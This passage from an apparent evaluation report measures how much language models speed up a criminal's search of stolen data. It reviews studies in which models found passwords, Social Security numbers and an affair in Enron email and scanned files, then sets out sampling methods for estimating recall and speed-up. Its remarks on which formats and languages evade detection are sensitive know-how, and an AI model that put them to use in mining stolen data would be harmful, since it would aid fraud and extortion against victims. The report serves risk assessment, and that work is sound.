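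The tool also handled some kinds of documents badly in the test. It could not use dates stored outside the text, so only 17 of the 93 documents it flagged for a category limited to 2023 belonged there. In a category made up largely of spreadsheets and charts, it flagged only 13 of the 57 documents that reviewers had tagged. It could not tell whether a box on a form was ticked, and it often confused the blank parts of a template with what somebody had filled in. About 6% of the documents never reached the model because they had no readable text, or too little or too much of it, and in stolen data such documents could include the spreadsheet most valuable to a fraudster.

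These weaknesses were found in a tool that ran on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and some came from how the tool prepared the documents rather than from the model. Newer models can examine the image of a page as well as its text, so testers should measure performance on forms and spreadsheets again before assuming that these formats still protect a victim.

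## Language models searching for secrets in email and scans

The legal studies tested whether a model could recognise responsive documents. Carlini and colleagues came closer to a thief's search by looking for passwords, identity numbers and blackmail material in public collections. In Enron's email, a language model found about twice as many passwords as an older tool, with fewer false alarms. In scanned government files, it found five times as many Social Security numbers. The study did not measure how much either method missed, and newer models have replaced the ones it used. Some later tests have known answers, so they can measure recall.

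### Passwords in Enron's email

The older tool was Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a data-loss-prevention tool. Companies use such tools to spot confidential data before it leaves their network. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) describes Google's product as a rule-based system that relies on dictionaries and text patterns. Such rules work well for card numbers, which have a standard format, but a password can be almost any string, so detecting one usually requires clues from the nearby words.

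| Search of Enron's email | Language model | Google's tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passwords found | over 600 | slightly over 300 |
| Precision | over 95% | just under 70% |
| Cost of processing all the emails | about $60–100 | $1.50 |

If these counts cover only real passwords, a reviewer would have to discard about 130 of the tool's results but only about 30 of the model's. The model also did better on card numbers and Social Security numbers.

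The gap was much wider in some languages. Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the documents, half of which contained passwords. The older tool found roughly 330 passwords in English and did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish, but it found 233 in Japanese and just 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The model's results varied by only about 6% across languages. A model's command of languages might therefore add little to a password search of Berlin's files, which are presumably mostly in German, but much to a search of files from Cairo.

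### Social Security numbers in scanned pages

In March 2025, the US government released 2,343 files about the assassination of President Kennedy, containing 83,741 scanned pages. A language model read the page images directly and picked out 767 different numbers that looked like Social Security numbers. Researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 708, a precision of 92.3%.

In the older method, Tesseract, a free program, turned the images into text, and data-loss-prevention tools then searched the text. Tesseract transcribed 369 of the numbers correctly, but the tools recognised only 142 of them. Tesseract had sometimes garbled the words "social security number" or placed them far from the number they described.

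Tesseract therefore lost nearly half of the confirmed numbers, and the search rules missed about three-fifths of the rest. Better rules could have found more of them, though probably with more false alarms. The size of the model's lead depends heavily on how well someone sets up the older tools. If the rules had found all 369 numbers that Tesseract preserved, the lead would have shrunk from five to one to less than two to one.

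The comparison also covers only numbers that the model found, so the 369 excludes any that Tesseract read correctly and the model missed. The model refused to transcribe 1,067 page images, just over 1% of the total. Because some pages in the collection list hundreds of Social Security numbers, a few unread pages could contain many numbers, and a few pages that Tesseract read badly could explain much of the gap.

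### Photographs, recordings and an affair

Precision was far lower for photographs. Carlini and colleagues had a model search a million random images from LAION, a public collection of five billion images from the web. The model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were, a precision of 6%. At an estimated one cent per image, the search would cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each sensitive image found. Still, a person could check 210 images in minutes, and an office's folder of scanned invoices would contain a much higher share of financial documents than the web does.

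One of the researchers also supplied 540 photos from his own phone. The models extracted relatives' identities, dates of birth and addresses, along with medical information from a scanned invoice. The paper describes only what the models found, although he could have listed the sensitive items beforehand and counted how many they missed. It also describes only what a model found in 680 Enron phone calls and meetings. For at most $15, the model went through about 23 hours of recordings and found three clearly incriminating conversations.

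The search that found the affair mentioned earlier required judgment. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the emails of one Enron employee at a time, for 150 employees, and asked it about the people each employee wrote to. It correctly identified one employee's affair with a coworker, which no other model they tried could do reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars.

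This shows that a model can connect clues spread across many emails, which a pattern-matching tool cannot do. But recall can't be calculated from this one success, because nobody has counted the affairs and other blackmail material in Enron's email. The paper also doesn't include the number of wrong guesses the model made about people's relationships, so an extortionist could not tell how many false leads to expect.

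### How the study compares with document review

In e-discovery, the opposing party would ask what the search had missed. Carlini and colleagues checked what the searches flagged but report no sample of the unflagged documents, so their results show the model's recall only relative to the older tool's. If Enron's email contains 650 passwords, the model found more than 90% of them and the older tool less than half. If it contains 2,000, the model found about 30% and the older tool about 15%. The model found about twice as many in either case, but an intelligence service looking for one particular password would be much more likely to find it in the first.

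The study also didn't include a classifier trained on labelled examples. Such a classifier might do quite well, because people often write similar words around a password even though the password is unique. Google's tool may also not be the strongest of its kind. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) notes that commercial data-loss-prevention products combine pattern matching with machine-learning classifiers. Rule sets also vary in quality. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) audited two pattern-based detectors and found that precision on phone numbers was nearly zero for one and about 30% for the other. Google's tool is a reasonable baseline for customary practice, but it doesn't represent well the best search a thief could run without a language model.

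The Enron emails could support a fuller comparison. *SARA* (2024) builds on 1,702 of them that Berkeley students labelled by hand, with categories such as "purely personal". *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) tests statistical classifiers and three language models on sensitive emails. It also automatically extends the labels to about 500,000 emails. Testers should be wary of using these automatic labels to score a language model, since they could contain the same mistakes as the model's answers.

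Human checking time is a smaller problem. The paper treats it as free when estimating that the model pays for itself once a password is worth $0.40. But the model's list was only about 200 entries longer than the tool's, and a much larger share of its entries were real passwords. Checking would matter more for the affair, because someone would have to read the emails to confirm it.

The models may have learned the Enron story in training, which could have helped them find the affair but probably not hundreds of obscure passwords. The models are less likely to have seen the Kennedy scans in training, because the government released them only two months before the paper came out.

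Despite these gaps, the study is good evidence that cheap models in 2025 found more passwords and identity numbers than a standard rule-based tool. The advantage was largest in poor scans and in languages the tool handled badly. Sampling the unflagged documents would not change how many more genuine passwords the model found. The exact counts matter less, as Carlini and colleagues warn, because people emailed passwords more often in Enron's day. For blackmail material, the study shows only that a model can sometimes find it.

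### Newer tests with known answers

The source files that scientists upload with their papers to the preprint site arXiv often contain private comments. Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) studied these files in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*. They mixed 300 invented comments, 200 of them sensitive, into real comments from 1,000 papers, which let them count the secrets that were missed.

Fifty of the planted comments contained credentials such as passwords. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5 72B each found all 50. GPT-5 raised three false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4 raised none, and Qwen, which anyone can download, raised two. TruffleHog, a pattern-based scanner, found four. But TruffleHog is designed for software repositories, and the test included passwords described in ordinary sentences, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

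The researchers then ran Qwen on comments from 100,000 real papers. The run took just over five hours, cost about $50 and found 47 sets of login credentials. They checked all 47 by hand, but only about a tenth of the other personal data and private disputes that the model flagged. As in the Enron study, they do not report checking a sample of the unflagged comments.

Their October 2025 prices suggest that the Enron figures went out of date quickly. They estimate that processing all the papers would cost $101 with GPT-4o mini, one of the two models behind the $60–100 Enron estimate. Llama 3.3 70B would cost $27, and it labelled 76% of the planted comments exactly right, compared with 68% for GPT-4o mini. The most accurate model, GPT-5, reached 83% but would cost $840.

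Newer tests also include trained classifiers. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared several ways of finding personal data, including names, addresses and account numbers. Presidio is a free tool that relies mainly on rules. Privacy Filter is a small classifier that OpenAI converted from a language model, and it can run on a laptop. Uppala also trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual text model, on labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores.

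| | General invented texts | Invented medical consultations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presidio | 43% | 27% |
| Privacy Filter | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 70% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 500 labelled examples | 89% | 44% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 1,000 labelled examples | 92% | 47% |

XLM-RoBERTa easily beat GPT-4o on the general texts after training on only 500 labels. On the medical texts, GPT-4o stayed well ahead even after XLM-RoBERTa trained on all of the roughly 3,600 available examples. The comparison slightly favors XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted overlapping matches from it but required exact matches from the others. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so a current model might do better. Still, the results suggest that the baseline for routine personal data should include a trained classifier, and that such a classifier may be easier to beat on text where meaning depends on context.

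Privacy Filter's results vary just as much. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.5% recall and 75% precision for passwords and keys in software code. In short invented sentences, recall was 71% when a phrase before the secret explained what it was, and 36% when the secret stood alone. A thief's notes file full of bare strings would therefore be harder to search than the 96.5% figure suggests.

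### Disputed labels for simple strings

A benchmark's answer key can be unreliable even for identity numbers. De Bourcy and colleagues found about 10,000 pieces of personal data that their main benchmark had failed to label. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found the opposite problem in a related benchmark. It labelled a string as a passport number, although the sentence only reminded somebody to bring it and nothing indicated a passport.

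Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, wrote detailed definitions and had GPT-5 Mini relabel the benchmark. In five categories, including card and Social Security numbers, 59–86% of the items marked positive in either set of labels were positive only in the original set. Their own small detector had 92% recall on Social Security numbers when scored against the new labels and 24% against the old ones. Neither set is clearly right, since two newer models that reviewed a sample of the removed items agreed with the removal about 70% of the time.

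The researchers trained the detector on GPT-5 Mini's labels, so scoring it against the new labels favours it. But it also had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels, compared with 11 of 14 under the new ones. The researchers had set each detector to raise a false alarm on no more than 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. At that rate, a search of 100,000 worthless files for one type of identifier would flag about 100 of them, few enough for a person to check. The detector processed about 60 texts a second on one graphics card, so it could search half a million in under two and a half hours.

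### Clues that reveal something only together

*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests a simpler version of the judgment needed to find the affair. It contains 5,000 invented messages with planted clues that reveal a private fact only in combination. For example, a guest who asks for a cold fridge, carbohydrate counts and a juice box by the bed probably has diabetes. The searcher has to find every clue in a group and name what they reveal, and gets partial credit for finding only some of the clues.

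On this scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 77% recall and 74% precision, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 64% recall and 72% precision. Existing privacy detectors found almost nothing. On a sample of 200 messages, four human reviewers working alone had 17% recall, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5. Training on examples also helped. A small model trained on 3,500 of the messages reached an F1 of 80% on new messages, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 76%.

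These figures probably overstate what a thief could do, because every model received a profile of the sender that included the true facts and only had to find the clues. A thief would also have to work out what the clues meant. The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the reviewers were the benchmark's authors and language models had helped create and check the clues. Each group of clues sits within a single message, whereas the clues to the Enron affair were scattered across one employee's whole mailbox.

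## Estimating what a search missed

Carlini and colleagues could count the passwords that a model found in Enron's email, but not those it missed. Reading all half a million messages is impractical, so a tester has to estimate recall from a random sample that people read and label. Small samples and mistaken labels can both make the estimate badly wrong. In the Redgrave study, the human team estimated its recall at 100% from its own check, while an independent sample gave an estimate of 64%.

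### Where to draw the sample

The simplest method draws files at random from the whole collection. If the sample contains *a* valuable files that the search flagged and *b* valuable files that it did not flag, then

recall ≈ a / (a + b)

Suppose a search of 1,000,000 files flags 20,000, and someone reads all 20,000 and confirms that 8,000 are valuable. If about 1% of the collection is valuable, a random sample of 1,500 files will contain about 15 valuable ones. If the search flagged 12 of those 15, estimated recall is 80%. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, runs from 52% to 96%. The interval is wide because the estimate depends only on the 15 valuable files, even though someone had to read all 1,500 to find them.

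An elusion sample makes better use of the reading already done. The tester samples only the unflagged files, because somebody has already read the flagged ones. If the search found F valuable files and left U files unflagged, and a sample of n unflagged files contains r valuable ones, then

recall ≈ F / (F + U × r/n)

Here U is 980,000. A sample of 1,500 unflagged files contains 3 valuable ones, so elusion is about 0.2%. That implies about 1,960 missed files, so recall is 8,000 out of 9,960, or about 80%.

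Oard and Webber give the standard way to put an interval around such a rate, the Clopper–Pearson method. It finds the lowest and highest elusion rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. A sample of 1,500 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 3 or more valuable files if true elusion were 0.041%, and the same chance of containing 3 or fewer if it were 0.58%. Multiplying both rates by 980,000 gives between about 400 and 5,700 missed files, so recall is between 58% and 95%. Even if the sample contained no valuable files, the interval for recall would extend down to 77%.

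Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. The chance that a particular file enters the sample is its inclusion probability, and each valuable file found counts for one divided by that probability. If stratum s has N_s files, and the tester reads n_s of them and finds r_s valuable, then

total valuable files ≈ the sum of N_s × r_s / n_s over all strata

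This helps most when the tester can guess where the missed files are. Suppose the software scored 50,000 of the unflagged files just below its cutoff, and these near misses contain 1,500 of the 1,960 missed files. Reading 750 near misses and 750 of the other 930,000 files gives an estimate about as accurate as reading a simple random sample of 2,900 unflagged files. But each valuable file found among the near misses now counts for 67 files, while each one found among the other 930,000 counts for 1,240. If the tester finds 22 valuable near misses and nothing else, estimated recall is 85%. Finding just one valuable file among the other 930,000 as well would cut the estimate to 75%.

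Oard and Webber work out a similar case in which nobody has yet checked the flagged documents, so the sample has to cover those too. A search flags 5,000 of 500,000 documents, including half of the 5,000 relevant ones, and the tester can read 2,400. The table shows the range that would contain 95% of the estimates of the number of relevant documents.

| How the tester divides the 2,400 readings | 95% of estimates fall between |
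|---|---:|
| Simple random sample of everything | 3,172 and 7,190 |
| 1% to the flagged documents | 3,352 and 6,730 |
| 10% to the flagged documents | 3,583 and 6,622 |
| 50% to the flagged documents | 3,275 and 7,144 |

With the 10% split, about 1,360 readings would give as narrow a range as 2,400 readings in a simple random sample. The 50% split loses most of this gain because it leaves too few readings for the unflagged documents, although it measures precision better.

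Every file needs some chance of selection. Otherwise the recall estimate is only an upper limit, as Blair and Maron's was.

### Why low richness makes samples expensive

For a simple random sample, the width of the interval depends on how many valuable files the sample contains. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 246 valuable files (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). The table shows how many files the tester would have to read to find that many, and how long this would take at 60 files an hour.

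| Richness | Files to read | Hours |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.3% (the Redgrave documents) | 3,400 | 56 |
| 1% | 25,000 | 410 |
| 0.5% | 49,000 | 820 |
| 0.1% | 246,000 | 4,100 |

The size of the collection hardly affects how informative a sample is. If richness is the same, a sample of 25,000 files works as well for ten million files as for one million.

An elusion sample involves less reading, but not much less. In the million-file example, narrowing the interval to 75–85% would require reading about 19,000 unflagged files, nearly as many as the 20,000 files the search flagged.

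Lawyers often settle for much less. Many search protocols call for a sample of 2,399 documents, which Oard and Webber trace to the goal "95% ± 2%". A sample of that size guarantees that the 95% interval for any proportion it measures directly, usually richness or elusion, extends no more than 2 percentage points either side. The guarantee doesn't apply to recall. If 2,399 unflagged files in the example contained 5 valuable ones, the interval for elusion would be about half a percentage point wide, but the interval for recall would run from 63% to 92%.

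The early court protocols for TAR left unclear how accurately recall had to be measured. The protocol in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* set 75% as an acceptable recall but apparently set no standard for the accuracy of the estimate. The protocol proposed in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* specified a confidence interval for elusion but not for recall.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

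All of these intervals assume that the person labelling the sample is always right. Let π be the true share of valuable files among those sampled, α the share of worthless files that the labeller wrongly marks valuable, and β the share of valuable files that the labeller wrongly rejects. Then

measured share − true share = α(1 − π) − βπ

When π is tiny, the first term is much the larger, because there are far more worthless files to mislabel. The 1,500 unflagged files in the example contain 3 valuable and 1,497 worthless ones. A labeller who wrongly accepts just 0.5% of the worthless files will add about 7 or 8 false finds to the 3 true ones. This raises measured elusion from 0.2% to 0.7% and the estimated number of missed files from 1,960 to nearly 6,900, so estimated recall falls from 80% to 54%. Wrongly rejecting one of the three valuable files would only raise estimated recall to 86%.

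A labeller with an error rate of 0.5% would be doing well. The Redgrave reviewers accepted about 73 of the 927 sampled documents that the expert rejected, or 8%. Most of those documents were about opioids. A labeller would find holiday photos easier to reject, but even an error rate a tenth as high would spoil the estimate.

The remedy that takes the least work is for a second person to reread every file that the labeller marked valuable, here ten or eleven files. This person should read them mixed with rejected files and without knowing the earlier labels. Rereading only the accepted files raises estimated recall, because it can remove false finds but can't restore valuable files that the labeller rejected.

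Statisticians can also correct the estimate if they know α and β. But to measure these rates, someone more reliable has to relabel part of the sample, and Oard and Webber note that when TREC tried this in 2010, its authoritative assessors made errors too. An error rate as low as 0.5% is also hard to measure, since relabelling 1,000 worthless files would reveal only about five mistakes.

### Choosing an interval

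The example assumes the tester knows that 8,000 of the flagged files are valuable. If the tester has only sampled the flagged files, recall is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, and the Clopper–Pearson method no longer applies directly. TREC's Legal Track used a normal approximation, which gives an interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

This is easy to calculate and works well enough when a sample contains many relevant documents, but it fails when there are few. For the sample with 3 valuable files out of 1,500, the normal approximation gives an elusion rate between −0.03% and 0.43%. At the lower limit, the search would have missed a negative number of files and recall would be 103%. If the sample contained no valuable files, the approximation would give an interval of zero width and put recall at exactly 100%.

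Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that intervals based on this approximation often contain the true recall less frequently than they should. He recommends a Bayesian method that describes the number of valuable files in the flagged and unflagged parts as two probability distributions, each updated with the results of a sample from that part. A computer draws a random value from each distribution, calculates recall from the pair, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In Webber's tests across several kinds of search, these intervals contained the true recall about as often as they should.

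In the example, the method gives an interval of about 60–94%, close to the 58–95% from Clopper–Pearson. A better formula avoids absurd results, but the interval is still wide because the sample contains only three valuable files.

### Can an elusion sample certify a review?

At the end of a CAL review, the team often samples only the documents that nobody has read. The usual estimate of recall is the number of documents the reviewers marked responsive, divided by the sum of that number and the estimated number of responsive documents still unread.

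The reasons for this check are mostly practical. No one has read the unread documents, and rereading the rest costs money. American courts have also generally let the party that holds the documents choose the search method.

Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, argues against the elusion estimate in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. The estimate assumes that the reviewers correctly judged every document they read.

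| | Marked responsive | Marked not responsive | Unread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread documents gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The second figure is lower mainly because it counts 300,000 responsive documents that the reviewers read and rejected.

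Gaps this large can occur in real reviews. Forrest cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman, Cormack and two colleagues, based on a review of 169,000 documents. In the five instances he lists, the elusion-based method overestimated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points. In the worst, it estimated recall at 91%, while a sample of all the groups gave 55%. O'Halloran and colleagues call the assumption that reviewers label everything correctly "pure fiction".

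Several courts have agreed. In the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case, Grossman, as special master, wrote a 2018 order that required samples from all three groups. Forrest's example uses the same sample sizes. Judges later imposed similar sampling in lawsuits over assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, after the defendants had proposed only elusion samples. The judge in the insulin case was reluctant to dictate a method, but found that the defendant had not shown its own to be reasonable. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in the Uber and insulin cases, so he is not neutral, but his arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

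If the person who labels a sample of the reviewers' rejects has a broader idea of what is responsive than the reviewers had, some of the "missed" documents are really disagreements. In Forrest's example, the second labeller reverses 40% of the reviewers' rejections, which could mean that the reviewers were careless or that the instructions had changed. A lawyer defending a review has good reason to dispute such a figure. The problem matters less when a tester compares two searches, because the same labeller's standard applies to both.

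### The check that reported 100%

This happened in the Redgrave study. The human team checked quality by sampling only the documents that the software had set aside. None of the sampled documents was responsive, so the tool reported 100% recall.

The expert's blind sample covered the whole collection. The published percentages imply that its 73 responsive documents went to these places:

| What happened to the document | Responsive documents |
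|---|---:|
| Put forward by the software, accepted by a reviewer | 47 |
| Put forward by the software, rejected by a reviewer | 24 |
| Set aside by the software | 2 |

The team missed 26 of the 73 documents, and its check could have detected only two of them. The other 24 were in a part of the collection that the check never sampled. The Redgrave paper, which ACEDS quotes, says the 100% and 64% figures "answer different questions", and calls the 100% figure an accurate statement about the documents set aside. Even that may be generous, because finding two responsive documents in a sample of 1,000 suggests that the software had set aside roughly 90, though an estimate from two finds could easily be far off.

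Reviewers' errors can also spread through the software's training. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, it is left out of the set to be handed over. The software then treats it as an example of an irrelevant document and lowers the scores of similar ones, so some of them may never reach a reviewer. If the person who checks the unread pile shares the reviewers' misunderstanding, that person will reject them too, and the check will again find nothing wrong.

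Cameron stresses this loop, in which "the mistake teaches the system", but it seems to have done little damage here. The software still put forward 71 of the 73 responsive documents, partly because the team read three quarters of the collection. Nearly all of the loss came directly from the rejections. The loop could matter much more in a larger collection, where reviewers read only a few percent of the files.

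Keeling reports an elusion of 3% for the team. That figure covers the documents the reviewers rejected, but it still seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know that only 7.3% of the collection was responsive.

### The eRecall shortcut

Elusion and richness together do give an estimate of recall. This calculation is known as eRecall, and the e-discovery scientist Herbert Roitblat promoted it as a way to save effort. If N is the size of the whole collection, then

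recall ≈ 1 − (U × elusion) / (N × richness)

The Redgrave figures show that this can work. The human team left 88% of the sample unflagged, and 3% of those unflagged documents were responsive, which amounts to 2.6% of the collection. Since 7.3% of the collection was responsive, the team missed about 36% of the responsive documents, and recall was 64%. Unlike the team's own check, this calculation counts responsive documents that the reviewers rejected by mistake, because those are among the unflagged documents. It also suits legal practice, where lawyers often take one sample before the review to estimate richness and another afterwards to estimate elusion.

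The objection is that eRecall divides one small, uncertain count by another. In the million-file example, a first sample of 1,500 files would contain about 15 valuable ones, but by chance it could easily contain as few as 8 or as many as 23. Even if the elusion sample always contained 3, estimated recall would be 63% in the first case and 87% in the second. When richness is very low, the estimated number of missed files can exceed the estimated total number of valuable files, which makes estimated recall negative. If somebody has carefully checked the flagged files, as in the example, eRecall also doesn't use the best number available, the 8,000 confirmed finds.

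The shortcut therefore saves little work. It is reasonable when both samples are large and the same careful person labels them, but meeting those conditions takes most of the work of sampling the whole collection.

### What the law asks of a lawyer

Lawyers have also argued about whether anyone has to make these estimates. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response to a request for documents. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after "a reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable. A court must impose a sanction if a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification.

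Schieneman and Gricks (2013), in *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, argue that the rule places unique obligations on lawyers who use TAR. These lawyers know they will miss some relevant documents, and the software lets them estimate how many. Schieneman and Gricks accept that the law doesn't demand perfection, citing the judge in *Da Silva Moore*, who wrote that no lawyer could honestly certify a production from three million emails as complete, whatever the search method. But they conclude that lawyers should understand how each stage affects the result, from collecting the documents to training the software, and should validate the result by statistical sampling before signing.

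Grossman and Cormack replied in the same journal. They objected to making particular ways of training and testing the software legal duties, especially when lawyers who review by hand or by keyword rarely measure their recall. Such duties would make TAR more expensive and discourage lawyers from using a method that often works better. They thought a court should consider all the evidence about a search, not just a recall estimate, when judging whether it was reasonable.

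Grossman and Cormack seem to have the stronger legal argument, because a duty of reasonable inquiry applies equally to every method and doesn't specify a statistic. Schieneman and Gricks are right that someone who can measure a known loss should usually do so. Either way, a tester measuring uplift can't rely on a standard of reasonableness, because the test result is a claim about how much each search found. Every search therefore needs a recall estimate, including the keyword search and the human reading.

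### Testing until the target is met

A CAL review has no natural end, so the team has to decide when recall is high enough to stop. Many teams estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target, which makes recall look higher than it is.

Suppose a review has reached 70% recall and the target is 80%. The team draws a sample that contains 15 valuable files. There is a 30% chance that the review has already caught at least 12 of them, so that the sample meets the 80% target by luck. If the team allows itself up to three samples without improving the search, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

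The bias remains even if the team uses one sample throughout. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove this for a collection of N files that are all valuable, so that nothing but chance affects the result. The team labels a random sample of n files before the review begins, and stops when the review has reached half of them. The average recall at that point is

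½ × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

If a team stops reviewing once it has found half of the valuable files in a random sample, its average recall is less than one half unless the sample is the whole collection. Suppose the valuable files are lined up in the order the review reaches them. Ten sample files at random positions divide the line into eleven gaps, which are equal on average. The fifth sample file is therefore 5/11 of the way along on average, which gives 45% recall instead of 50%. With a target of 80%, the team stops at the eighth sample file and averages 8/11, or 73%. With 100 valuable sample files the average is 79%, so the bias is serious mainly when the sample contains few valuable files. When richness is low, larger samples of valuable files are often impractical to collect.

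Lewis and colleagues correct this by estimating the point in the review at which recall reaches the target. With ten sample files and a target of 80%, their formula places that point one fifth of the way from the eighth sample file to the ninth. In their illustration, the review reaches those two files at positions 18,307 and 22,151, so the estimate is 19,076, and the true position is 19,072. The team has to continue to the ninth sample file to make the calculation, which raises average recall to 9/11, or 82%. The correction never requires finding more than one extra sample file.

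Even with an average of 82%, many individual reviews stop too early. A second rule from Lewis and colleagues therefore guarantees a minimum recall at a chosen level of confidence. With 14 valuable sample files, a team that wants to be 95% confident of at least 80% recall has to find all 14. At exactly 80% recall, the team would find all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). With 100 valuable sample files, finding 87 is enough.

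A team that uses the smaller sample and reads until it has found all 14 files will usually overshoot its recall target. It stops at an average recall of 93%, compared with 86% for the team with 100 sample files, and the last few points of recall take the most reading. Lewis and colleagues conclude that a larger sample lowers the total cost in almost all scenarios.

Low richness can reverse this. On the gain curve for 100,000 files given earlier, moving from 86% to 93% recall took 1,000 more readings. At 0.5% richness, finding 100 valuable files by random sampling instead of 14 would take about 17,000 more. The larger sample reduces total reading only if the review is big. In a collection a hundred times larger with the same richness, the same gain in recall would take 100,000 readings, while the extra sampling would still take about 17,000.

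Teams can avoid sampling by using a heuristic rule, such as stopping when new finds become rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) proposes a rule called Quant, which uses a statistical model to estimate how many relevant documents exist and how many the review has found. Of the rules tested, a version of Quant that allows for uncertainty in the estimate came closest to the target recall, and it had the lowest total cost when the target was low. Such rules take little effort and are often good enough for someone who only wants to know when to stop reading. They can't guarantee a result, however, because the estimate may leave out a type of valuable file that the model doesn't recognise.

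In an uplift test, the tester should not use a group's own running estimate to decide when that group reached 80% recall. Software can produce a new estimate every few seconds, while a person using keyword search might check twice in a day. The group that checks more often has more chances to pass 80%, so it would appear faster even if both searches were equally good.

### One sample for every search

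An uplift test should score every search against the same random sample of the whole collection. The sample has to include files that a search flagged, files that a reviewer read and rejected, and files that the software could not open. The tester can sample some strata more heavily, as long as every file has a known chance of selection. With three searches, for example, the tester can sort the files into eight strata by which searches flagged them, much as TREC's Legal Track did, and read a larger share of the files on which the searches disagree.

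The labeller should work blind and should not have run any of the searches, and nobody should use the sample to train a classifier or revise a model's instructions. This independence also prevents the software from being scored unfairly. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, a 2024 paper by Cormack, Grossman, Harbison, O'Halloran and McManus, addresses this problem. Cormack and Grossman cite it as earlier evidence that a trained classifier can agree with an expert more closely than the reviewers who trained it do. Those reviewers' labels would therefore be a poor standard for scoring the classifier.

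Using the same sample for both searches also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the sample contains 200 valuable files. The language model found 160 of them and the baseline found 130, including 120 that both found. The model leads by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.6 points. If each search had its own sample of 200 valuable files, the margin would be about 8.6 points and the tester would have to label twice as many files.

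Mistaken labels among the files that no search flagged also do less harm to the comparison. Suppose the model found 8,000 of 10,000 valuable files and the baseline found 6,000, for recall of 80% and 60%. If files wrongly labeled valuable in the sample raise the estimated total to 15,000, the recall estimates fall to 53% and 40%. The comparison still correctly shows that the model found a third more than the baseline. But the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 13, and a tester who wanted to know how long the model took to reach 80% recall would wrongly conclude that it never did.

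## Turning review results into a speed-up figure

Once testers know the recall of two searches, they can calculate a speed-up by dividing the effort of one by the effort of the other. The Redgrave study's published hours give a speed-up of 62, but the same study also supports a figure of about 3 or about 1, depending on the baseline and on whether a person reads what the software flags.

### Measures for different thieves

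The basic formula is

uplift at recall r = baseline effort to reach r / effort with the model to reach r

Effort can mean working hours, elapsed time, documents read or money. A result of 1 means the model made no difference, and a result below 1 means it slowed the search down.

This formula suits a fraudster who wants to find most of the valuable records in the data. A fraudster who can move on to another victim's data might care more about the cost per valuable record. The measure for the extortionist is still the time to find the first few valuable files, and for the intelligence service it is still recall at a fixed budget.

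An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two people search 100,000 files, 500 of them valuable, and each reads 60 files an hour. One spends an hour finding a first valuable file, then uses CAL, with the results shown in the earlier gain curve. The other spends five hours writing and testing criteria for a language model, which flags 600 files in no particular order, 450 of them valuable. A file counts as found only after the person has read it. Labour costs $40 an hour, and running the model costs $30.

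| Measure | CAL | Language model | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hours to the first 3 valuable files | 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Valuable files found in 8 hours | 290 | 135 | 0.5 |
| Hours to 80% recall | 13.5 | 13.9 | 1.0 |
| Hours to 90% recall | 27 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Cost per valuable file at 90% recall | $2.42 | $1.40 | 1.7 |

The model slows down the extortionist but speeds up the fraudster, because its user spends time on set-up before seeing any files, while CAL's user spends the extra time later, when valuable files become scarce. With a ready-made set of criteria, the model would be faster than CAL in every row of the table.

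Search researchers have their own versions of these measures, and *Goldilocks* (2021) describes two for the effort needed to reach a set recall. Depth for recall is the share of the collection that someone has to review, here 750 files out of 100,000, or 0.75%. Work saved over sampling subtracts that share from the share that someone reading at random would have to review, which gives 80% − 0.75%, or 79.25%. A method that needed twice as much reading would still score 78.5%. At low richness, work saved over sampling therefore barely reflects differences that matter a great deal to the person reading. *Goldilocks* notes that neither measure includes the work of labelling the training documents.

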